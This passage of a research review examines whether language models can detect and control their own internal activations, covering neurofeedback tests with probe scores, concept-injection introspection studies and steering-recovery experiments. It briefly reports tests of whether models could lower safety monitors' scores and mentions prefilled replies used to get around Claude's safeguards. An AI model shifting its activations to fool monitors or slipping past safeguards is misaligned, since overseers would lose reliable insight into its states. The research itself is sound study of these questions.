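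Models succeeded at all three tasks to some extent. They controlled the moral direction best, and they did better with more examples. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote its own sentences, it could sometimes push the projection further than ordinary sentences did. When the researchers supplied the sentence, the effect was much smaller, and in early layers it was close to zero. Word choice therefore seems to have produced much of the effect in the free-writing task.

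The control was also not very selective. In Llama 3.1 8B, examples labelled according to one direction also changed the activations along others. For the highest-ranked principal components, examples labelled by some other direction usually controlled activations along that component better than examples labelled by the component itself. This control was much less precise than a veto, which has to be specific to the unwanted process.

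In the abstract of the published paper, Li and colleagues conclude that models can monitor "only a small subset of their neural activations". They say they do not claim to have found metacognitive abilities beyond those that models already show when learning from examples in a prompt.

### What the examples give away

Suppose the sentences labelled 1 describe helping strangers and those labelled 0 describe cheating. Anyone who reads them can guess that 1 stands for good behaviour and write another sentence about helping. Aoki and colleagues point out that a model could do the same, and its words would then produce the right activations. They call this the trivial mechanism. In the metacognitive mechanism, the model would use information about its own activations to change them.

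To separate the two, Song and colleagues propose that a test should require privileged access, meaning that the model must be able to use something encoded in its internal states that an outsider can't reliably work out from the text it reads and writes. Their example is temperature, a setting that determines how randomly the software picks tokens. One study had reported that a model could identify its own temperature, but Song and colleagues showed that it was judging by the style of its text. When they asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature whatever the actual setting, and another model could judge the temperature just as well from the same text.

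The objection also applies to predicting labels, since a model can classify a sentence as moral just by understanding it. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tries to rule this out by altering a model's activations from outside and testing whether its reports change. The paper reports a causal link between the two. But a model also uses its activations to understand the sentence, so altering them may change how it understands the sentence, and its report could then change even if it wasn't monitoring itself.

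Even supplying the sentence doesn't fully answer the objection. Aoki and colleagues argue that the model may plan to write something kind, which may affect its activations while it processes the inserted sentence. This seems a stronger objection to privileged access than to control. A model that represents kindness while processing an unrelated sentence has changed its activations without changing its words, much as Claude did when told to think about aquariums. But the model doesn't have to consult its activations to do this.

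### Repeating one sentence for a score

Aoki and colleagues designed a test with no labelled examples. They told the model to maximise its score in a game, but to reply with exactly the same sentence on each of 50 turns. After each reply, they applied a linear probe to the average activation on the sentence and showed the model the result as a number from 0 to 100. The model also judged at each turn whether the sentence was, for example, positive or negative, but these judgements did not affect the score.

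Each sentence went through three versions of the game. In the first, a more positive probe reading gave a higher score. The second reversed the score, so a sentence that would have scored 70 scored 30, and the third gave random scores. A model that could control its activations to win should have made the reading more positive in the first version and more negative in the second.

When the researchers tested sentiment at the middle layer, the probe's output rose in all three versions. If they had run only the first version, the rise would have looked like successful control. Something other than the goal, perhaps the repetition or the growing length of the conversation, must have caused much of the rise.

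The researchers tested four models with probes for sentiment, morality and truth at five layers, and measured both the probes' outputs and the models' own judgements. The first and second versions differed significantly in the predicted direction in 45 of the 120 comparisons, but every effect was smaller than half a standard deviation. The significant results were unevenly spread, with 24 involving sentiment and 19 coming from one model, Qwen3-8B.

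The individual p-values give another reason for caution. Of the 60 one-tailed comparisons that used the probe's output, 24 were significant. But at least 11 others had p-values above 0.99, which means the output clearly differed in the wrong direction. Successful control can't explain those cases, so the scores seem to shift activations for other reasons too.

The models did no better when they were told in the prompt that the score came from a probe on their activations, but not told what the probe measured. In that case, 38 of the 120 comparisons were significant.

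The test could also miss real control. The probes classified only 73% of test sentences correctly on average, so the scores were noisy. Fifty turns is also a short training period. Li and colleagues note that neurofeedback experiments in neuroscience typically last hours or days, long enough for lasting changes in the connections between neurons, whereas a model's weights stay fixed during the conversation. Aoki and colleagues accept that failing their test does not show that a model lacks the ability.

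### Letting another model write

Aoki and colleagues showed that models could have learned from the examples which sentences to write, but not that this explained the earlier results. Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues tested that explanation in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* by giving the writing to a second model. They call the model that writes the sentences the writer and the model whose activations determine the score the subject. When a model plays both roles, its score could move for any of three reasons:

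| Why the score might move | Model writes for itself | Another model writes | Fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The writer learns from the scores which sentences do well | Possible | Possible | Not possible |
| The model chooses sentences by using access to its own activations | Possible | Not possible | Not possible |
| The subject changes how it processes a sentence, whoever wrote it | Possible | Possible | Possible |

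Only the second and third rows involve control of activations as Baldelli and colleagues define it.

In their first experiment, five models each served as writer and as subject, in every combination. At each turn, the writer produced a sentence of 10 to 20 words. The researchers fed it to the subject as if the subject had written it, computed a score from the subject's activations and showed the score to the writer. In one session, Qwen3.5-27B tried to raise its own score. Its sentence about an ancient library scored 78, but its next one, about a mysterious artifact, scored 21.

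A writer could easily guess how to move a sentiment score, so the researchers chose 42 readouts, most of which had no obvious relation to the text. Six were ordinary probes for sentiment, morality or truth. The others included lower-ranked principal components, directions that a separate language model could not reconstruct from the words, and measures of how sharply the activations turn from one token to the next. The researchers rescaled every readout so that the median sentence scored 50 and nearly all ordinary sentences fell within a range of 100 points.

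They paired every session with a control session that had the same instructions but random scores. Subtracting the control removes the effects of the instructions and of the growing conversation. But real scores could still shift the activations in a way that has nothing to do with the goal. The researchers therefore ran sessions with an instruction to raise the score and sessions with an instruction to lower it. These invented results for one readout show why both are necessary:

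| Instruction | Reading with real scores | Reading with random scores | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the score | 58 | 53 | +5 |
| Lower the score | 54 | 51 | +3 |

Real scores raised the reading by 5 points when the model was supposed to raise it, but also by 3 points when it was supposed to lower it. Only the 2-point difference depends on the goal, so only that difference is evidence of control.

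If models use access to their own activations to choose sentences, they should do better when they write for themselves. A direct comparison could mislead, because some writers are better than others and some subjects' scores are easier to move. Baldelli and colleagues estimated both effects from the pairings of different models and used them to predict how far each model would move its own score:

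expected movement = average movement + writer's skill + subject's ease of movement

Suppose outside writers move scores by 6 points on average, and one model is 9 points better than average as a writer but 2 points harder to move as a subject. That model should move its own score by 13 points (6 + 9 − 2). If it moved its score by 20, the extra 7 points would be evidence that it had used access to its own activations.

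No model did significantly better than expected. By the twentieth turn, Gemma-4-31B had moved its own readouts by 24 points in the instructed direction and Qwen3.5-27B had moved its own by 11, but both moved other models' readouts by similar amounts. The other three models moved their own by less than a point. Gemma and Qwen had apparently learned which sentences moved the readouts, even though the readouts were designed to be hard to guess. With only five models, the comparison could have missed a small advantage from a model's access to its own activations.

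The results also limit how much Gemma and Qwen could have changed the way they processed the sentences. When Mistral Small 3.2 or OLMo 3.1 wrote the sentences, the readouts of Gemma and Qwen did not move in the instructed direction, even though both subjects still processed the instructions and scores along with each sentence. If they had been changing their processing substantially, their readouts should have moved regardless of which model wrote the sentences.

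### Fixing the sentence

A small change in processing could still go unnoticed in the first experiment. To look for one, Baldelli and colleagues inserted the same sentence as the model's reply at every turn, so that the model wrote nothing. They tested ten models with 40 sentences for 30 turns each. The table compares the results with those of free writing:

| Model | Free writing: points moved in the instructed direction | Fixed sentence: gap between "raise" and "lower" |
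|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 11 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Not tested | 1.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 24 | 0.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, Mistral Small 3.2, OLMo 3.1 32B | Within 1 of zero | Within 0.2 of zero |
| Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B, Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B | Not tested | Within 0.2 of zero |

Fixing the sentence separates control of activations from choice of words because the model has no words to choose. For a given sentence and instruction, the real and random sessions differ only in the scores they display. The activations on the sentence can still vary, because attention brings in information from the instruction and the earlier scores. Subtracting the random sessions removes the effect of the instruction alone, and comparing "raise" with "lower" removes any shift that real scores cause under both instructions. The remaining gap means that the model processed identical words differently depending on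 both the real scores and the goal.

The gaps are statistically reliable but small compared with the range of ordinary sentences, which is about 100 points. Relative to free writing, they are even smaller than they appear in the table, because each gap combines the movement under "raise" with the movement under "lower". Gemma moved its score the most when it could write, but had the smallest gap of the three models that showed an effect. This is further evidence that it had succeeded mainly through its choice of sentences.

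In the two Qwen models, the gap appeared within the first few turns and persisted, whether or not the prompt explained how the score was computed. Gemma's gap appeared only in the last turns, and by the end it was visible only when the prompt included the explanation. In the Qwen models, most of the effect was about two thirds of the way through the network, and there was very little at one third. Direct instructions to think about a concept also have most of their effect in the second half of a model's layers.

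These results are compatible with those of Aoki and colleagues. Qwen3-32B, the only model in both studies, produced few significant results in their study and showed no clear gap in this one. The three models that showed a gap are all newer. When Baldelli and colleagues used safety monitors as the readouts, no model learned to lower the monitors' scores on average, though one could raise them. Direct instructions produced similar results.

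### Responding to scores without self-monitoring

Even a reliable gap doesn't show that a model monitors its own activations, because the scores are part of the text, and text can change activations without such monitoring. Baldelli and colleagues leave open whether the effect is introspection, and they don't know how the scores produce it. Whether it is introspection matters for veto control, which requires a system to detect an unwanted process before stopping it.

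The model may be responding to signs of success or failure. Suppose a score for pleasant feeling drifts upward as the conversation gets longer. A model told to raise the score then reads a series of successes, while a model told to lower it reads a series of failures. Success has pleasant associations and failure unpleasant ones, so the score might rise in the first case and fall in the second. The model would then appear to control the score when it was only responding to what it had read.

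Random scores contain no steady run of success or failure, so subtracting the control sessions would not remove this effect. Baldelli and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such a difference between real and random scores. But this explanation probably doesn't account for the whole result. Most of the 42 readouts have no obvious connection with success or failure, and if the score drifted downward, the same mechanism would move the reading in the wrong direction.

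The model could also learn from its earlier activations without representing them as its own. Each copy of the sentence comes just before its score, so the activations on the score can pick up information, through attention, about how the model processed that copy. When writing later copies, the model could then draw more on turns with good scores and reproduce whatever was different about them. Its activations would gradually move in the rewarded direction without any part of the model representing the change. This would be closer to the training of Fetz's monkeys than to a person noticing a thought and deciding to end it.

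To test whether the model is only responding to the numbers, researchers could show it scores replayed from a session with a different sentence. These scores would look realistic but would not depend on the model's current activations. Human studies use a similar control, called sham feedback, in which one person sees scores recorded from another. If the gap between "raise" and "lower" remained, the model would not need feedback about its own activations to produce it. Baldelli and colleagues considered this control but did not use it, because any choice of session to replay would be arbitrary. Replaying several sessions and averaging the results would make that choice matter less.

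If the gap disappeared with replayed scores, the feedback would have to depend on the model's own activations to produce the gap, but that wouldn't show that the model monitors itself. Researchers would then need to trace how the feedback changes the model's processing by intervening inside it, for example by blocking attention from the current sentence to earlier scores.

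## Whether models notice and stop unwanted content unprompted

Vetoing unwanted content starts with noticing it, which a model doesn't have to do by itself when it is told to avoid a named concept or change a score. To test whether a model notices unprompted, researchers add a concept vector to its activations and leave the concept out of the prompt. Like an intrusive thought, the added concept is unrelated to the task, but it comes from the researchers rather than the model's own processing.

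A model may get rid of such content without vetoing a thought. It may read the strange words it has just written and correct them, as a person might when rereading an email. Or training may have given it such a strong habit of answering the question that it returns to the topic without detecting anything.

### Asking a model whether it detects a thought

Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into them and would do so on half of the trials. He then asked, "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?" On injection trials, he added the vector for a word such as "dust" at one layer, from just before the question until the end of the answer. A trial counted as a success if the answer was coherent, claimed a detection and named the right concept. The claim also had to come before any mention of the concept, because a model steered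 towards dust tends to write about dust and could then infer from its own text that something was wrong.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. The production models (the versions Anthropic released) gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

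Weak injections usually went undetected, and very strong ones took over the answer. With injections in later layers, the model sometimes noticed the injected word only after writing it. In one answer, Opus 4.1 began by denying any injected thought, then wrote "amphitheaters", remarked that this was odd and changed its answer to yes. It may have been reacting to its own text, so Lindsey didn't count such cases as successes.

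Lindsey also tested whether the vectors made the model more likely to say "yes" to any question. He injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in affirmative answers. He also tried inviting the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so it could mention the injected word without claiming a detection. Opus 4.1 still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials.

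All of these prompts tell the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had recognised the concept. Detection that depends this much on the question is weak evidence that a model would notice an unwanted concept while doing something else. Lindsey never asked the model to remove the concept, and he kept adding the vector at every token, so his experiment doesn't test whether a model can stop unwanted content.

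### Knowing that something is wrong without knowing what

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B claimed a detection on 54% of trials with a usable answer, and Llama 3.1 405B on 32%. They named the right concept much less often, at most 14% of the time for Qwen and 13% for Llama. Neither model gave a false alarm, but Qwen had only 30 control trials and Llama only 50.

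When the models named the wrong concept, they often said "apple". It made up 75% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong names and was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21%. The models tended to guess common, concrete and pleasant things. If they had partial access to the injected concept, their mistakes should often have been close to it, such as "bread" for "toast". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the detection is content-agnostic, meaning that the model can detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is.

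Wrong guesses come by definition from trials on which identification failed, so they can't explain the correct ones. Three further experiments address those:

- In the first, the researchers made the model appear to have said the injected word, such as "Bread", before the question. This helped it name the concept more than it helped it detect the injection. In Qwen, the largest gains were 18 percentage points for naming and 11 for detection.
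- In the second, they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt. Qwen detected it about as often as before, but for injections from the middle of the network onwards, its answers mentioned the concept much less.
- In the third, they counted words. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer, and correct ones came after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer.

These results suggest that a correct name often comes from the continuing push towards the word, which takes time to overcome the default guess.

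Some of Qwen's claimed detections probably came only from a tendency to agree. With injections at one of the layers where detection worked best, Qwen claimed in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many other layers, it said a different model had received an injection as often as it said it had received one itself. Lederman and Mahowald found detection rates higher than all of these only at certain layers, and they base their claim that the model detects anything on those layers.

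An alarm that doesn't identify what triggered it would be of limited use for vetoing unwanted content, because the model couldn't tell from it which of several processes to stop. The alarm could still prompt the model to return to its task, much as a reader who realises only that her mind has wandered can go back to the page.

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) report that a model had more access to injected content. They injected one of nine concepts into an earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested whether it could identify the concept. Its answers carried 0.61 bits of information about the concept, and 1.05 bits when the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. Perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts would carry 3.17 bits. Lederman and Mahowald object that an injection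 can make a word more probable without the model recognising that the word was injected.

Both teams found that a model can register an injection internally even when it denies noticing one. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to show which word that layer makes most likely. On trials where Lederman and Mahowald's models answered "no", the odds of "yes" in the middle layers were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, then fell in the last layers. In Pearson-Vogel's experiment, the document about introspection raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Tests that rely on what a model says could therefore miss much of what it detects.

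### Responding to anything unusual

Lederman and Mahowald ask whether a model can identify what it has detected, while Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether it has detected a change in its activations at all. In Lindsey's design, every injection also makes the model's state unusual, so a model that detected only that something was unusual would give the same answers.

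They separated the two with a "gaslight" condition, in which they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had reproduced Lindsey's pattern of few false alarms and a fair number of detections, but both also frequently classified the gaslight trials as injections. When the researchers added a third answer for manipulation through the text, Llama performed near chance and favoured the injection answer, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

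The two-answer version is less damaging than it looks, because a model that has just read that it is obsessed with volcanoes has, in a sense, had a thought put into it, and its only other choice was to report nothing. The three-answer version is fairer, and the models failed it too. But vetoing a thought doesn't require knowing where it came from. A person can stop replaying a quarrel without knowing what set it off, and Singh and colleagues also don't treat knowledge of the source as a requirement for self-monitoring.

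A more serious problem for veto control is that a mechanism for detecting unusual activity might miss the thoughts that need stopping. An injected vector is a large disturbance of a kind rare in ordinary use. An unwanted thought of the model's own, such as a recurring association, would be a normal product of its training and might not register as unusual. Singh and colleagues point out that even a simple rule, such as printing "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number gets too large, could detect injections reliably without monitoring any thought.

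They also found evidence that models could do Li and colleagues' labelling task from the input text alone. For labels based on a principal component, a simple classifier given only the input words' initial vectors, before any layer had processed them, did about as well as the models. For labels based on morality, the researchers shuffled the training labels, which left a direction in the activations with no link to morality. The models' accuracy then fell almost to the level they would reach by always choosing the more common label.

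### The circuit behind the answer "yes"

The strongest evidence that detection involves more than a bias towards "yes" comes from tracing it inside a model. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, did this in Gemma 3 27B with 500 concepts. Lindsey is one of the co-authors. They broke the computations of the MLPs into simpler units called features and found that detection works in two stages:

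1. The injected vector activates "evidence carrier" features in the layers just after the injection. There are hundreds of thousands of these, and different concepts activate different ones.
2. The evidence carriers suppress "gate" features in later layers. The gates normally push the model to answer "no", so suppressing them allows it to answer "yes".

When the researchers reset the most important gates to the values they have without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' values from injection trials into trials without an injection, the model claimed to detect one up to 25% of the time. The gates therefore help cause the model's answer. Naming the concept depended on largely separate mechanisms in later layers, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's results.

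This circuit connects detecting a concept to reporting it, but a veto would need to connect detection to stopping the concept. The gates hold back the answer "yes", not the concept. When the researchers began the model's answer for it, the model still named the concept on 46% of trials after they reset the gates, down from 58% before. Macar and colleagues didn't look for a route from the evidence carriers to anything that weakens the concept, so one may exist. To find out, researchers could stop the injection partway through an unrelated task, block the evidence carriers on some trials and measure whether the concept lasts longer on those trials.

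Training largely determines whether the model reports what it detects. Before post-training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection on about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. OLMo 3.1 32B, which is available at several stages of training, began to distinguish trials with an injection from those without only after it was trained to prefer better answers over worse ones. Training can also suppress reports of detection. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction that makes Gemma refuse requests, detection at a fairly low injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. They suggest that training to refuse also teaches models to deny having thoughts.

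Gemma and Qwen3-235B both detected fewer injections and gave more false alarms when they were asked only whether they noticed anything unusual, with no mention of injections. Like Lindsey's result with Opus 4.1, this suggests that the detection mechanism works best when models are asked to detect injections.

### Disowning a word

In his other experiment on detection, Lindsey didn't mention injections to the model. He showed it a sentence, asked which word came to mind, and then wrote the answer himself, using an unrelated word such as "bread". Writing part of a model's reply for it is called prefilling. In the next turn he asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Models usually replied that it was an accident.

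He then repeated the conversation but injected the concept of bread while the model was processing the sentence, before "bread" appeared in its reply. Opus 4.1 now disowned the word much less often and sometimes invented a reason for having chosen it. Injecting a different concept, or injecting bread after the prefilled word, didn't have this effect. The model's answer therefore depends partly on its activations before the word appeared. Lindsey suggests that the model checks the word against a record of what it had been about to say. The effect was strongest when he injected the concept slightly over halfway through the network. The best layer for detecting injected thoughts was later, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

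Another explanation is that the injection changed what the sentence seemed to be about, which would make "bread" a reasonable association. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy the sentence exactly, which shows that the injection hadn't overwritten the words. But a model might copy a sentence correctly and still associate it with bread.

On either explanation, the model judges a word already in the conversation, and only when someone asks, so it hasn't stopped a thought. Habit may also contribute, because Anthropic trains Claude to resist out-of-character prefilled replies, which people use to get around its safeguards. When Lindsey planted a matching thought, the model usually accepted the intrusion as its own rather than vetoing it. Metzinger's meditator makes a similar mistake when she takes credit for a change of attention she didn't bring about.

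### Recovering in the middle of an answer

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, come closer to testing for an unprompted veto, because they didn't tell the model about the injection or ask it to look for one. They asked five models 38 everyday questions, such as how to fold a fitted sheet, and steered each answer towards an unrelated topic by adding a feature's direction at every token. Another language model identified places where the answer explicitly started again, with words such as "wait, that's not right", and scored each attempt. The researchers adjusted the steering strength for each feature so that first attempts averaged about 30 out of 100.

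In one example, Llama 3.3 70B had to explain how to calculate a probability while the researchers steered it towards body positions. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, announced that it had made a mistake and then gave a mostly sound explanation. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75. The results for all five models were as follows:

| Model | Steered answers | Started again | Started again and improved |
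|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4,877 | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,512 | 1.2% or less | Under 1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 4,914 | 1.2% or less | Under 1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4,668 | 1.2% or less | Under 1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 4,948 | 0.1% (5 answers) | Under 1% |

Even the best model, Llama 3.3 70B, recovered less than 4% of the time, although this count leaves out answers that returned to the topic without saying so. McKenzie and colleagues can't tell whether it did better because of its size, design or training. They also steered it at an earlier layer than the other models, about 41% of the way through the network compared with 48–62%. They chose that layer partly because it gave clearer recoveries, and it leaves more later layers that could counteract the steering.

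Without steering, the models restarted none of their 7,892 answers. But those answers were on topic from the beginning, so this doesn't show whether a model that restarts is reacting to the steering or to the text it has written.

### Rereading or resisting

To separate the two, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of answers that had gone off topic under steering. They gave each opening to Llama 3.3 70B as the beginning of its own reply and let it continue without steering. The model restarted its answer in 7–13.5% of cases, and about 95% of these new attempts were better. Under steering, it restarted only 2–3% of its answers to the same questions, and about half of the new attempts were better.

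The off-topic text alone is therefore enough to make the model start again, even without unusual activations to detect. The simplest explanation is that the model corrects what it has already written. The difference in frequency is less informative, because the researchers needed long off-topic openings and so excluded questions on which the steered model corrected itself early.

It is harder to explain how the model stays on topic afterwards, while the steering continues. Once it has written a few sentences about probability, those sentences themselves make more sentences about probability likely. McKenzie and colleagues estimated this effect by giving the steered model an on-topic passage as long as the text that followed a real correction, and scoring how it continued:

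| Text scored | Average score |
|---|---|
| Steered answer with no passage | 8.7 |
| Steered continuation of an on-topic passage | 30.4 |
| Steered text after a real correction | 54.5 |

On-topic text accounts for about half the improvement. The rest could come from internal resistance to the steering or from the wording of the correction, since "I made a mistake" may be a stronger cue than ordinary on-topic text.

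Selection could also explain part of the difference. The last row includes only episodes that the researchers classed as recoveries, meaning by their definition that the second attempt was better than the first. For the middle row, they scored whatever the model wrote next. A fairer comparison would include every answer in which the model started again, whether or not the second attempt was better.

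McKenzie and colleagues also looked for features that cause these corrections. They paired questions with the right answers and with answers to other questions, and picked out 26 features whose activity differed between the two pairings. When they set these features to zero during steering, 5.5% of answers started again, down from 7.4%, and 2.8% recovered, down from 3.8%. Removing random features with similar activity didn't reduce either share.

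These features therefore contribute to self-correction, but about three quarters of recoveries happened without them. They don't form a simple detector of distraction, because about half of the features were no more active on off-topic text than on on-topic text. When the researchers repeated the test on 20 new questions, recoveries fell from 5.0% to 3.8% with all 26 features removed. Each condition had fewer than 240 answers, so the comparison is between roughly 12 recoveries and 9, too few to confirm the effect.

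The 26 features became less active after a correction but stayed at about twice their usual level, and the answer about probability still contained a stray reference to optics. The steering evidently still had some effect. McKenzie and colleagues didn't track the steered topic itself in the later layers, so the model may have kept representing body positions throughout and only stopped writing about them.

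Unlike in the copying task, nobody told the model to correct itself in this experiment, though the user's question still set the goal and training rewards staying on topic. When the prompt did tell Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, it started again in 31.7% of answers instead of 7.4%. About half of those attempts succeeded with or without the instruction.

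Training can produce the same pattern. McKenzie and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on invented answers that each contained an off-topic passage, an admission of the mistake and a new attempt. The training applied only to the text from the admission onwards. The more of these examples they used, the more often the model started again under steering, but its new attempts were no more likely to be better than its first. A model can evidently learn to write that it has made a mistake without getting better at overcoming the steering that caused it.

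## Telling compliance from veto control

When a test begins with an instruction, anyone who succeeds is complying, but may also be exercising control. A volunteer who keeps the word ROACH out of mind at a red cue has done what the experimenter asked, and so has a model that represents aquariums less strongly after reading "don't think about aquariums". Similarly, a patient who holds her breath at her doctor's request is both complying and controlling her breathing. The doctor learns that she can hold her breath, but not whether she would do it unasked.

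### Three charges in "mere compliance"

The complaint that a result shows "mere compliance" can mean at least three things, and each calls for different evidence.

Compliance with an instruction not to think about something can mean that only outward behaviour changed, as if a patient told to hold her breath had kept her chest still but gone on taking shallow breaths. Ramnauth and Scassellati suggest that if a language model still represents a concept it never writes, a small change to the prompt could bring the concept out. To answer this objection, researchers have to measure what happens inside the person or model while outward behaviour stays the same.

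It can also mean that the instruction directly set the inner state, without any process monitoring it. If the doctor had covered the patient's nose and mouth, her breathing would have stopped without her controlling it. The attention tag that Lindsey proposes would work this way. He also thinks that a model told to think about a word probably uses much the same mechanisms as it would to talk about the word. "Don't think about aquariums" might then be little more than "don't talk about aquariums" applied a few layers earlier. Answering this objection requires evidence that the content came up, that the system registered it, and that it would otherwise have lasted longer.

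Finally, the complaint can mean that the control is real but appears only when someone else asks for it. In that case, the patient does control her breathing, and the only doubt is about her independence. Answering this complaint requires a test in which nobody else has set the goal.

| Test | Only outward behaviour changed | The instruction set the inner state | Control only at another's bidding |
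|---|---|---|---|
| White-bear reports | Open | Partly answered | Open |
| Think/no-think with intrusion ratings and a recall test | Largely answered | Partly answered | Open |
| Copying task | Answered | Open | Open |
| Neurofeedback on a fixed sentence | Answered for three models | Partly answered | Open |
| Unannounced steering of an answer | Open | Partly answered | Partly answered |

Each partial answer has a different weakness. Participants told not to think of a white bear seem to notice the thought and change the subject, but the only evidence is what they say. In think/no-think experiments, the electrical signal of an intruding word soon ends, though the word may be fading by itself. In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, the instruction often left out what the score measured, so it couldn't have set the reading directly, but the scores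 might have shifted the reading without any monitoring. McKenzie and colleagues never told their models about the steering, yet Llama 3.3 70B seems to have caught its mistakes largely by reading what it had already written.

The results in different rows can't be combined either. The copying task shows that activations can change while the words stay fixed, and the steering experiment shows a model correcting itself unprompted. But the two experiments involve different models and probably different mechanisms, so they don't show that any one model can do both at once.

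### Is control that works enough?

If something inside a model detected an unwanted concept and weakened it, the model might be controlling its thoughts, or one part of the model might merely be regulating another.

On a functional view, compliance counts as veto control if it does the same job. Metzinger's definition of mental autonomy is functional in this sense. The philosophers Kammerer and Frankish take a similar view of introspection, which Zakharova describes and criticises in *Missing the Subject*. Kammerer and Frankish count a system as introspecting if it represents its own current mental states in a way that can guide what it is doing. The system doesn't have to be conscious or represent those states as mental. But they exclude a scientist who works out her own mental states from her behaviour or brain scans, so a model that only rereads its own text wouldn't qualify either.

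The functional view gives experimenters something to look for and applies the same rule to brains and computers. It also sets a minimum for what counts as control. Lindsey notes that every model controls its activations in a trivial sense, since its weights determine them. He is interested in something closer to the deliberate control people have over some of their thoughts.

Zakharova objects that self-regulation is too common to show introspection. People sweat and fight infections without being aware of the monitoring involved. She also describes a smart heating system whose thermostats compare readings across rooms, adjust the temperature and send updates to the owner's phone. Nobody would say that the house introspects. Kammerer and Frankish could reply that room temperatures aren't mental states. Zakharova answers that the mechanism could still be the same in both cases. If the temperatures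 happened to track the owner's moods closely, then under their definition the owner could "introspect" by checking her phone.

This is a good argument against inferring a self from self-regulation, but a weaker one against control, because the heating system does control the temperature. If the system cools every room that gets too warm, it may also fail the condition that a veto can be withheld. But a more sophisticated system might leave a room warm because a cold night was coming, so the ability to withhold a veto won't always distinguish people from heating systems.

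The objection is more serious for Metzinger's claim that the whole person exercises the veto. A circuit in a person's brain might suppress stray thoughts automatically, the way sweating cools her skin. She would then have fewer intrusive thoughts without having vetoed any herself.

A functional account can also try to capture this difference. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) responds to the work of Gurnee and colleagues. In it, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache argue that a conscious machine would need two properties. One is global availability, meaning the system can use a piece of information flexibly for many purposes, such as reporting and reasoning. The other is self-monitoring, meaning the system can gather information about itself and use it in its reasoning.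 By this standard, a detection that could only trigger damping would resemble sweating. If the system could also report the detection, weigh it against a plan or ignore it, the veto would look more like something the whole system did, though Zakharova would still ask who was doing the detecting.

### Do people get credit that models are denied?

Laboratory evidence alone does not make a much stronger case for veto control in people than in models. Participants in white-bear and think/no-think studies act on request, as models do. Some avoid the unwanted word by not reading the cue, which changes their inner state without any monitoring. Their reports can also mislead. In choice blindness, which Dehaene and Naccache mention, people fail to notice that an outcome differs from what they chose. Claude Opus 4.1 did something similar when it accepted a planted word as its own and invented a reason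 for it.

The objection that a model was only following an instruction to suppress a thought applies equally to participants in white-bear experiments, who are told not to think of a white bear. Training alone doesn't justify holding models to a different standard, since a person's upbringing also shapes what she tries not to think about. But training may have rewarded the behaviour being tested, such as staying on topic, so experimenters need to check whether a model does anything beyond what that habit would produce.

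Other differences in treatment are better justified. Most of us know from experience that people stop thoughts in daily life without being asked to. A human experiment therefore measures how well people do something we already believe they can do, whereas an experiment on a model has to show that the model can do it at all.

Models are also trained on human writing that includes descriptions of people trying not to think about things. A model can therefore produce words that would be evidence of a mental state in a person without having that state, which philosophers call the gaming problem. This is a strong reason to distrust a model's reports about stopping a thought, but a weaker reason to distrust a change in its activations while it copies a fixed sentence. The problem may still extend to words such as "damn" in the Jacobian lens.

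A measure can also lose its meaning when researchers carry it over from people to models. Patrick Butlin and three co-authors make this point about theories of consciousness in their part of the same commentary. These theories mostly explain what distinguishes conscious from unconscious states in humans, so they can leave out conditions that all human states share. The same caution applies to measures of suppression. Lower activity in the hippocampus suggests that a person has stopped a memory because we already know that people have memories and what the hippocampus does for them. We have much less background knowledge for interpreting a lower projection in a model.

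Zakharova thinks the most important difference is that debates about human introspection assume a subject who persists through time, which she argues nobody can assume about a language model. Following the philosopher Jonathan Birch, she notes that each step of a conversation is a separate processing event, possibly in a different data centre, and that little more than the chat record connects the steps. This matters for a veto because noticing a thought and then ending it takes time.

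One reply is that Zakharova herself allows that someone might credit a subject that exists for only one step with introspection. Another is that the chat record isn't the only connection between steps. Through attention, a model also draws on its activations at earlier tokens, and Lindsey could change whether Opus 4.1 disowned a word by altering those activations. This connection is thin compared with a person's memories and lasting desires, but it might be enough for noticing and stopping within a single answer.

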